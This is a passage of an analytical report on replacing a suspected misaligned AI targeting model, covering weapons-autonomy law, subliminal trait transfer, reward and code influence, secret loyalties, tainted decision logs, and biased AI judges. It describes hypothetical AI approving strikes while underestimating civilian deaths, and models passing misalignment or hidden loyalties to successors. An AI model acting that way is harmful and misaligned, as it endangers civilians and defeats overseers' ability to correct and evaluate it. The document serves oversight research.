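The White House memorandum mostly concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Like the supply-chain designation of Anthropic, these provisions affect whose model a military uses but do not limit what the model may decide.

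If Model A were misaligned and its developer discovered the fault first, the developer would have to persuade the government to act, because it could not switch the model off on its own. This could make the model slightly harder to stop. The government may adopt only systems that are "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. Replacing Model A with Model B would count as corrective action under that definition.

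### Rules that bind weapon systems

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is a Pentagon directive that Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting.

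The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Model A does not fire weapons. It runs in a headquarters and assigns targets to other units, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the directive does not apply to it.

A decent counterargument is that the missile and Model A might together amount to an autonomous weapon system. Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it engages targets that an operator has selected, and an operator is a person. When Model A selects the target, no person has made the selection. One could reply that the crew who launched the missile selected the target by entering its position, even though they were only following an order. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right but acknowledges that this would require a new definition,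 which suggests that the present one does not clearly cover the whole chain.

The answer matters because the directive contains a provision similar to one in the first delegation order. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a base against a mass missile attack. If an approved weapon's algorithms later change so much that the original approval no longer covers it, the weapon needs both reviews again. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that commanders can still exercise appropriate judgment. So if the directive applied to the targeting post, replacing Model A with Model B could oblige senior officials to ask how much the arrangement leaves to humans.

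That safeguard has two weak points. A broad enough approval might cover Model B from the outset, just as an order that names "the approved system" would. The deputy secretary may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which a coalition in the middle of a war could easily claim. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* covers notification of such waivers, so there would at least be a record of them.

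The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon seems not to have published a revision by the deadline, though it may have finished one and withheld it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April. The memorandum says only this about the update's content: the Pentagon should be deliberate in adopting AI, the systems it adopts must "respect the chain of command", and the update must fit the policy of faster adoption.

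A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what the updated directive would do to prevent friendly fire. He asked about both autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. If the new directive covers such recommendations, it would govern much more of a headquarters' work than the 2023 text does. Outsiders might still struggle to see how it worked in practice, since DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the existing directive.

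Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a wider rule in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would cover any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department operates, so it would apply to Model A whether or not a targeting post counts as a weapon. Commanders would have to be able to understand the system's context, supervise it or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

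Model A could probably keep its post under Kelly's bill, because a general who may interrupt the strikes has the power to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" them, and the detailed design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The stricter requirement, certification by the Pentagon's chief tester, covers only weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. Where it applied, Model B would have to pass new tests before taking over, because certification requires them after any significant software update. The bill would also require regular checks that operators can still identify targets and assess threats by hand. That provision would help most with returning the role to humans, because it would preserve the skills officers need to do the work.

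Much of Kelly's bill has gone into a larger one, the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the act on 10 June, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require systems to record how they selected their targets. Those records are the evidence that the investigators in the running example would want most. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's less detailed version tells the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, and leaves it more discretion. In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive.

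International law is no further along. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces the ministry's statement beside a much less favourable news report. Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed a mandate to do so. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the compromise leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding, and attributes the weak wording to arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

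The news report describes the weapons at issue as able to kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Strikes that Model A approves would fit that description, since no human gives the order. But the convention is about weapons, and states that wanted to protect an AI's command role could say that every missile involved was an ordinary one with a crew.

### Rules that bind a role

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. This protects a step in a process, whichever model is in use. It is fairly weak, because it is a statement of policy that uses the word "should". It also refers to decisions by the president, so it is unclear how it would apply in the emergency that Eisenhower had in mind, when somebody else decides.

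The Senate committee's draft is firmer and would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang quotes it. Under that rule, a delegation order could not give the power to either Model A or "the approved system", so no successor could inherit it. The draft would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

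None of these American rules, in force or in draft, reserves the decision to launch a conventional strike for a human in the same categorical way. A coalition could write such a rule for its own targeting post in one sentence, such as "Only an officer may approve a strike." It would then lose the speed it wanted when it gave Model A the post, which may be too great a loss in the middle of a war. It would also have to repeal the rule openly before any later model could take the post.

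## How an incumbent model can shape its successor through training

A delegation order can give Model B all the powers that Model A held. Model B may also inherit some of Model A's behaviour, because developers now use existing models to make new ones. A model's *lineage* is everything it inherits from earlier models: its starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), training data, code, reward signals and tests. If Model A's fault lies in Model B's lineage, the fault could remain after the coalition removes Model A.

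An incumbent can influence a successor's training through five channels. It may also help to test the successor, which causes separate problems.

| Channel | What passes | Does it need intent? | Does a new supplier block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Whatever later training leaves unchanged | No | Usually, unless both suppliers start from the same model |
| Text the incumbent wrote | Its facts and errors, and sometimes traits the text never mentions | No | It blocks most hidden transfer, but not what the text says |
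| Reward signals | Preferences of the model that does the scoring | No | Only if the new supplier scores answers with an unrelated model |
| Training code | Choices about data, rewards and settings | Not for a bug; probably for steering towards a chosen aim | Only if the new supplier did not use the incumbent to write code |
| Wartime decision logs | The incumbent's rulings, right and wrong | No | No, because the military supplies the logs |

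### Starting weights

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often make a new model by training an old one further. The new model starts with all the old one's weights, so a fault in the old model can survive if the later training doesn't correct it.

Further training on good data may not remove the biases a model already has. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers with higher scores. Developers usually build reward models from existing language models. One developer had trained two reward models on the same data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest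 scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama-based model favored "Freedom".

The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training and then stayed roughly the same. Bringing the two close together took around 100,000 or more comparisons between answers, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and a third model, Alibaba's Qwen. A preference for freedom over love is harmless and easy to measure, but nobody has tested whether a tendency to underestimate civilian harm would be easier or harder to train away.

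Changing supplier usually changes the starting weights too, but two companies can build on the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The coalition would therefore need to know which weights Model B started from as well as who made it. A newer version from Model A's developer is the riskier choice in this respect, though it may be the quickest to install.

### Text written by the incumbent

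Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can pick up errors that appear in the text and, more surprisingly, can sometimes pick up traits that do not appear there.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call *subliminal learning*. They released their paper in 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026. In the best-known experiment, they told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and used them to train a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1. Students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models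 through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

In another experiment, researchers used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with negative associations from the data, but the student still produced harmful answers. When a user complained about her husband, it recommended murdering him in his sleep, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Cloud and colleagues warned that data from a misaligned model "might transfer misalignment to later versions of the model or to other models", even if developers had removed the overt signs.

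A teacher model can pass on its traits by accident. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research group FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper for Nature, told Live Science he thought accidents at the largest AI companies were more likely than misuse. But the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledged that a favourite animal is a simple trait and more complex ones need further study.

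### The mathematics of a shared start

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why the starting point matters. Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let θ₀ be the weights with which both teacher and student start. Training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*, to θ₀ + *d*. Write *z*(θ) for the outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the student's training prompts. For a small change,

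*z*(θ₀ + *d*) − *z*(θ₀) ≈ *J d*

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

The student still has the weights θ₀. It learns by reducing half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a small positive step size η, its first step is

*s* = η *J*ᵀ*J d*

The matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is positive semidefinite, which means that *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*J d* is never negative, whatever *d* may be. Multiplying the student's step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

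*d*ᵀ*s* = η *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*J d* = η‖*J d*‖² ≥ 0

The number cannot be negative, so the student cannot have moved against the teacher. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs used to train the student.

All of this holds whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change came from one small training step that reduced its errors on some task, the student's step will also reduce its errors on that task, or at worst leave them unchanged to first order, even though the student never saw the task.

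The guarantee covers the overall direction of change, not every trait. Suppose a model has two weights and its only visible output is their sum, so *J* = (1, 1). If the teacher's weights change by (3, −1), its output rises by 2. With η = 0.1, both of the student's weights rise by 0.2. The dot product of the two changes is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the student has moved with the teacher overall. But its second weight rose while the teacher's fell, so a trait that depended only on that weight would have moved the wrong way.

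A student that starts from different weights has a different Jacobian, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides *d*. Its first training step may therefore move it toward the teacher's change or away from it.

The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect through a whole training run in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

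Over 100 runs, the students learned to read an average of 55% of digits correctly without training on any, compared with 10% for guessing. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each training step that pointed towards better digit reading, accuracy fell to about 10%, but the students matched the spare outputs as well as before. The part they removed was tiny, because the steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit reading. But the steps leaned slightly towards that direction 78% of the time, and the effect added up.

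This remedy would not help the coalition much, because Kitkana and Arora had to know which trait to remove, and the coalition's investigators cannot yet say what is wrong with Model A. A gentler method, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, does not require knowing the trait, but it reduced accuracy only to 49%.

Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, where the approximation above no longer holds. It also weakened when the student saw only the ordinary outputs for one task. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to imitate only its answers about digits. Students with a simple network made the clothing error 41% as often as the teacher, while students with a convolutional network, a common design for images, hardly made it.

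Language models add a complication, because in the owl experiment an instruction gave the teacher its preference without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a similar process can still occur. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, called a steering vector. A student that imitates the teacher's numbers learns to shift its own activity in much the same direction. When the team cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, nearly all the effect disappeared. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why the preference rarely passes between them.

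### How far subliminal learning reaches

The effect may depend on how the developer trains the student. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

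The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, the students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%, close to the 9% for a model without this training. Blank and colleagues likewise found that students picked up preferences only under low-rank training, although students given full training still learned a weaker version of the steering vector.

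This objection is serious because a developer building a major new model would ordinarily train all its weights. But LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Kitkana and Arora trained every weight in their small network, and the student did better than chance in all 100 runs. The GPT-4.1 results came through OpenAI's training service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose. The derivation does not settle the matter because it establishes only the direction of the first step, not whether the step is large enough to notice.

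*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removed the signal. A coalition that had to reuse Model A's reports could therefore have an unrelated model reword them first. This would protect against hidden traits but would leave any false casualty figures in place.

A successor might also acquire a trait related to the incumbent's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models one of 30 preferences at a time and measured how much each of the 30 rose in the student. In 678 of 900 cases, some other preference rose more than the teacher's own. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. All the students started from the same model as the teacher, and a preference for a colour is very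 different from a view about civilian deaths. Still, if faults transfer as these preferences did, testing Model B only for Model A's exact fault could miss a closely related one.

Switching to a new supplier blocks most transfer of this kind, but ordinary text can carry a preference from one company's model to another's. In a LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning across models*, researchers had Google's Gemma answer everyday questions with a hidden fondness for a subject such as New York or Stalin. They removed every answer in which keyword filters or an AI judge detected the subject. After training on the remaining answers, models from two other developers still came to favour the subject, or sometimes a related one, such as Lenin instead of Stalin.

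Commenters objected that this was not really subliminal, because the text still contained faint clues. For example, the New York answers kept recommending public transport as a solution to climate change. The commenters are probably right about the mechanism, and that makes the result more relevant to a change of supplier. Associations between a city and its trains exist in the world, so any model may learn them, including one from a new supplier.

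The incumbent might be able to shape its successor by selecting training text, without writing any. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) selected examples from existing datasets so that models trained on them acquired preferences or personas that the examples did not show. The same selection worked on models with different designs. If Model A had chosen which reports went into an archive, the archive could reflect its preferences even if it wrote none of the reports.

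### Reward signals

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers. Human scoring is slow, so another model often does it. If the incumbent does the scoring, its preferences help determine what the successor learns to do.

A model can influence another model's preferences with very little information. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge model told to love a certain animal then picked the best and worst, so the student learned only which of two sequences the judge preferred. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal, and training on the reversed choices moved it away. A second round sometimes strengthened the effect.

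The results were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. The main experiment also relied on the judge's internal probabilities, which a developer might not use when a judge simply writes its verdict. The judge and student were copies of the same model, and it is not known whether the effect would occur between different models.

A model used as a judge can also pass on its preferences openly. Suppose Model B's developer used Model A to score draft rulings during training, and Model A gave higher scores to drafts that approved the target. Model B would then learn to approve more targets, whatever weights it started from. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if Model B's developer were a different company that used Model A as a convenient source of expert opinion.

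Replacing the judge with human officers would help, but it might not remove all of Model A's influence. Officers could not score millions of answers, so the developer would probably train a reward model on a sample of their judgments. If the developer built that reward model from Model A, some of Model A's preferences could remain, as Llama's and Gemma's did in experiments by Christian and colleagues.

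### Training code and AI-led research

AI increasingly writes the programs that choose the data, calculate the rewards and run the training. According to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, reported both figures in a brief, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). At that volume, engineers probably can't read each line as closely as they once did.

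Claude also does a good deal of the research. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models in August 2026, up from none in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it could complete most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. It was substantially involved in about 90% of the work, and about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

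An incumbent that writes training code can affect its successor through ordinary technical choices. A filter might discard reports of civilian deaths because they are in an unusual format. A line in the reward calculation might count a postponed target as a failure, so that the successor learns to approve more targets. Either could be an honest mistake. To steer its successor towards a particular aim, the incumbent would probably need to intend it and to understand how the training worked.

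The figures show that such influence is possible, but they are not evidence that it has occurred, because they measure how much of the work Claude did and not whether anything was wrong with it. The 90% covers all the company's code, much of which may have nothing to do with training, and a single line in a reward calculation could matter more than thousands of lines elsewhere. To show influence, investigators would need to find a code change that altered the successor's behaviour, or compare successors trained with and without the incumbent's help. No developer has published such a finding about a model it has released.

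Anthropic treats the risk as real but still in the future. It has warned that if AI systems build their own successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. People still supervise the work today, so a fault in the code also has to get past them.

A new supplier's engineers may have used the incumbent model to write the supplier's own code. Palantir, for example, used an Anthropic programming tool to build parts of Maven. The coalition would have to ask Model B's developer which models it used, and the developer may not have kept a record.

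### Secret loyalties

Some researchers worry that a model could deliberately pass traits on to its successor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes AI systems with *secret loyalties*. These systems appear to serve their users but actually advance someone else's interests. People with enough access inside an AI company might give a model such a loyalty. If that model then helped build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on, and a later model could eventually bring it into an institution such as the military.

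In their account, a person starts the chain and the models continue it. A misaligned model could in principle start such a chain itself, for an aim that no person gave it. Both cases are extrapolations, since there is no public evidence that a model in military use has a secret loyalty or has passed one to a successor. The second also assumes that the model has goals for what happens after its own removal. The coalition has no sign of such goals in Model A, whose suspicious estimates all concern its own rulings.

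A loyalty that appears only in special circumstances may be difficult to transmit by accident. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to take destructive actions mainly when a trigger phrase was present. Its students inherited none of this behaviour, though the researchers thought the teacher might not have learned it strongly enough. The result is mildly reassuring about accidental transmission, but a model might still be able to pass on such a loyalty deliberately.

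Changing suppliers would probably break such a chain, provided the new supplier had not used data or code from the old model. A newer version from the same developer would offer much less protection, because the same people and models could have worked on both.

### Wartime logs as training data

If the coalition wants Model B to rule well on targets, it will look for examples of past rulings. After two years it has about 438,000, all written by Model A. Each log entry contains the target's file, the estimate of civilian harm and the ruling. A developer could train Model B to predict the ruling from the file, which would treat Model A's decisions as the correct answers. This is an extrapolation, since no log of this kind is known to exist.

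Suppose that strikes on 60 of the 600 daily targets would each kill more than ten civilians, the threshold at which the delegation order requires a refusal. Model A underestimates the harm and approves all 60 every day, so after two years the log contains 43,800 wrongful approvals. Each time Model B correctly refuses one of these targets, training counts the refusal as an error and adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely.

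Adding a few corrections would not solve the problem. If a fraction *q* of the entries for these targets say "approve", and Model B gives approval a probability *p*, a standard measure of its average error is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. In the original log *q* is 1, so training pushes Model B towards certain approval. Now suppose that officers review 2,190 of the wrongful approvals and change them to refusals. At an hour each, that is roughly a year's work for one officer. It reduces *q* to 0.95. If Model B follows those probabilities, it will approve 57 of the 60 targets each day, and if it always gives the likelier ruling, it will approve all 60. The calculation assumes that Model B cannot tell which kinds of target the officers corrected. If the files contain a clear clue, such as an accurate population figure, the corrections could teach it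 more.

This can happen even if Model A is not misaligned, because the log would contain the same rulings if Model A had merely used a bad map. The investigators can therefore reject the log as training data without first deciding what was wrong with Model A. Model B might learn to approve the wrong targets without acquiring any aim that led Model A to approve them, but the effect on the people living near those targets would be the same.

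The coalition could try deleting the bad rulings and keeping the rest. Dang and colleagues tested something similar with AI agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher to delete things too readily, had it carry out harmless tasks, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. They then trained students on the remaining records. On ambiguous tasks, students that shared the teacher's base model chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training.

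Some of that increase had nothing to do with the teacher's flaw. When a similar teacher had learned only reversible actions, its students still chose a destructive one 6.9% of the time, apparently because the training had taught them to act at once instead of investigating. In a simulated system where students could investigate first and their actions had real effects, the flawed teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of tasks, compared with 11.2% for the other teacher's students. An AI auditor found only one additional suspicious record among 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the average transfer.

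The experiment is the closest available to the coalition's problem, but its results varied widely. Three training runs with the same models gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. All the students used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' doubts may apply. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average was 25.5% against a starting rate of 16.2%, and one of the three runs ended below that starting rate. Choosing a successor from a different supplier may therefore reduce what passes to it through a cleaned log, but this evidence is too weak to rely on.

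Changing supplier would not help if the log stays as it is, because the coalition itself would give the new developer the wrongful approvals, labelled as examples of good command.

A better option is to train Model B on what happened after the strikes. Model A erred by approving strikes it should have refused, so units carried them out, and the coalition may be able to find out how many civilians died. It could replace Model A's estimates with those counts and mark each approval as wrong where the actual death toll should have led to a refusal. However, wartime counts are often incomplete, and an undercount would still teach Model B to approve strikes it should refuse. This method also wouldn't reveal targets that Model A was wrong to refuse, since nobody struck them.

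Even if the coalition returns the role to humans, it may still use the log to train them. New targeting officers also need examples, and after two years Model A's rulings may be the only recent ones the coalition has. Officers who learned the job from those rulings could come to see the model's low estimates as normal.

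## When the incumbent helps to test its replacement

Officers who have come to see Model A's low estimates as normal may also have to decide whether Model B is fit to take over. Before the handover, the coalition needs to know whether Model B has the fault it suspects in Model A. Model A can influence the answer in several ways, even if nobody plans to include it in the tests.

The coalition might have Model A score Model B's practice rulings or write the practice cases. It might treat Model A's past rulings as the correct answers. It might also ask officers who have read only Model A's reports for two years which model they prefer.

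AI developers already use models to test and review other models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's Claude models and includes Claude's review of that assessment.

A model that writes test cases for its replacement can leave a gap that no judge will notice. Suppose Model A, the incumbent, writes 1,000 practice files for Model B, each with a site description and an estimate of the number of people there. If its estimates are too low for crowded buildings, the files will contain few targets that Model B ought to refuse. Model B could then pass every test without facing the situation that Model A misjudged.

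The influence of users' habits is harder to predict. By Emil Michael's account, Maven's users came to prefer ChatGPT to Claude, so people do not always favour the model they know. Users can also dislike a model for good reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves very hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. If the coalition's officers disliked Model B, the coalition could not learn from a survey whether the officers had found a fault or only missed Model A's way of writing.

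### Model A's rulings as the answer key

The quickest test would be to give Model B some old target files and count how often its rulings match Model A's. For example, the test could use one day's 600 files, ignoring postponements. As before, 60 of the proposed strikes would each kill more than ten civilians, and Model A wrongly approved all 60. The example assumes that Model A ruled correctly on the other 540.

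Let *a* be the fraction of files on which Model A is right, *b* the fraction on which Model B is right, and *c* the fraction on which both are wrong. With only two possible rulings, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so Model B's score is

(*a* + *b* − 1 + *c*) + *c* = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*c*

The last term rewards Model B for repeating Model A's mistakes. Here is how four possible successors would do.

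| Successor | Correct rulings | Errors shared with Model A | Matches with Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 600 | 0 | 540 |
| Corrects half of Model A's errors | 570 | 30 | 570 |
| Repeats all of Model A's errors | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Makes 60 errors, all on other targets | 540 | 0 | 480 |

The successor that fully repeats Model A's fault gets a perfect score. With a pass mark of 95%, the coalition would reject the successor that makes no errors and accept the one that is no better than Model A.

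A flawed answer key can still rank candidates correctly if their errors are independent of the key's errors. In that case *c* equals (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If Model A is right 90% of the time, a perfect successor would score 90%, and a successor that is also right 90% of the time would score 82%. The ranking fails when a candidate tends to be wrong on the same targets as Model A.

Real models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key to a multiple-choice test, then compared other models' scores with their true accuracy. Each model used as the key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key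 was wrong. A coalition looking for a better model than Model A would therefore be using a test biased against better models.

### AI judges and models like themselves

Instead of comparing answers, the coalition could have Model A read Model B's rulings and score them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested how models judge their own work. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then each chose between its own summary and one by a person or another model, without being told who had written which. All three favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 recognised its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own summaries.

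Those models are long out of date, and later researchers have questioned what such experiments measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right to always prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many earlier studies covered few models, or used the same group of models as both judges and competitors, so that each judge was compared with a different set of models. These are fair criticisms of the size of the effect, but quality cannot explain all of it in the 2024 experiment. For any two of the models, the preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, which would not happen if both judged the same summaries by quality alone.

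In the running example, Model A would be right to prefer its own ruling on some targets and wrong on others, and the coalition could not tell from the scores which were which.

Using a different model as the judge does not remove the problem, because judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judge models, which had no answer key, on written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure their accuracy. One judge, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen was right 41% of the time and the Llama 51%.

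To measure resemblance, Goel and colleagues asked how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 when two models agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1. Suppose Model A and Model B are each right on 90% of targets. By chance, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

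The judges' scores correlated strongly with κ, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation was legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They caution that this doesn't show resemblance causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

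The coalition could calculate κ for Model A and each candidate before choosing a judge. But chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are, so the coalition would first need targets whose correct rulings it knew from another source.

An AI judge may favour a candidate for reasons other than its resemblance to the judge. Researchers have found that some models favour other models facing removal. A candidate may also have learned to please AI judges in general. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

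### Several judges with the same errors

If one judge is unreliable, the coalition could ask several models and take the majority view. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues checked whether they do by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

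Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. If this trend continues, the best available judges will also be the most likely to share a mistake.

Both of those papers are from early to mid-2025, but a newer test suggests the same thing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

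None of these experiments involved targeting, and they measured factual errors, not misaligned aims. Two models can misread the same statute even if their aims differ. But a shared factual error could still spoil the coalition's test. If three judges all wrongly treat a district as empty, they will all accept a casualty estimate that is far too low, whatever caused Model B to produce it.

### Judging safety without an answer key

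Judging whether a model is safe to put in command is harder than checking whether it knows a fact, and there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a related kind of judgement by asking them which proposal experienced researchers had preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the paper estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

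The models that scored near 50% included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. But the results provide no evidence that models that are stronger at other work do better on this task.

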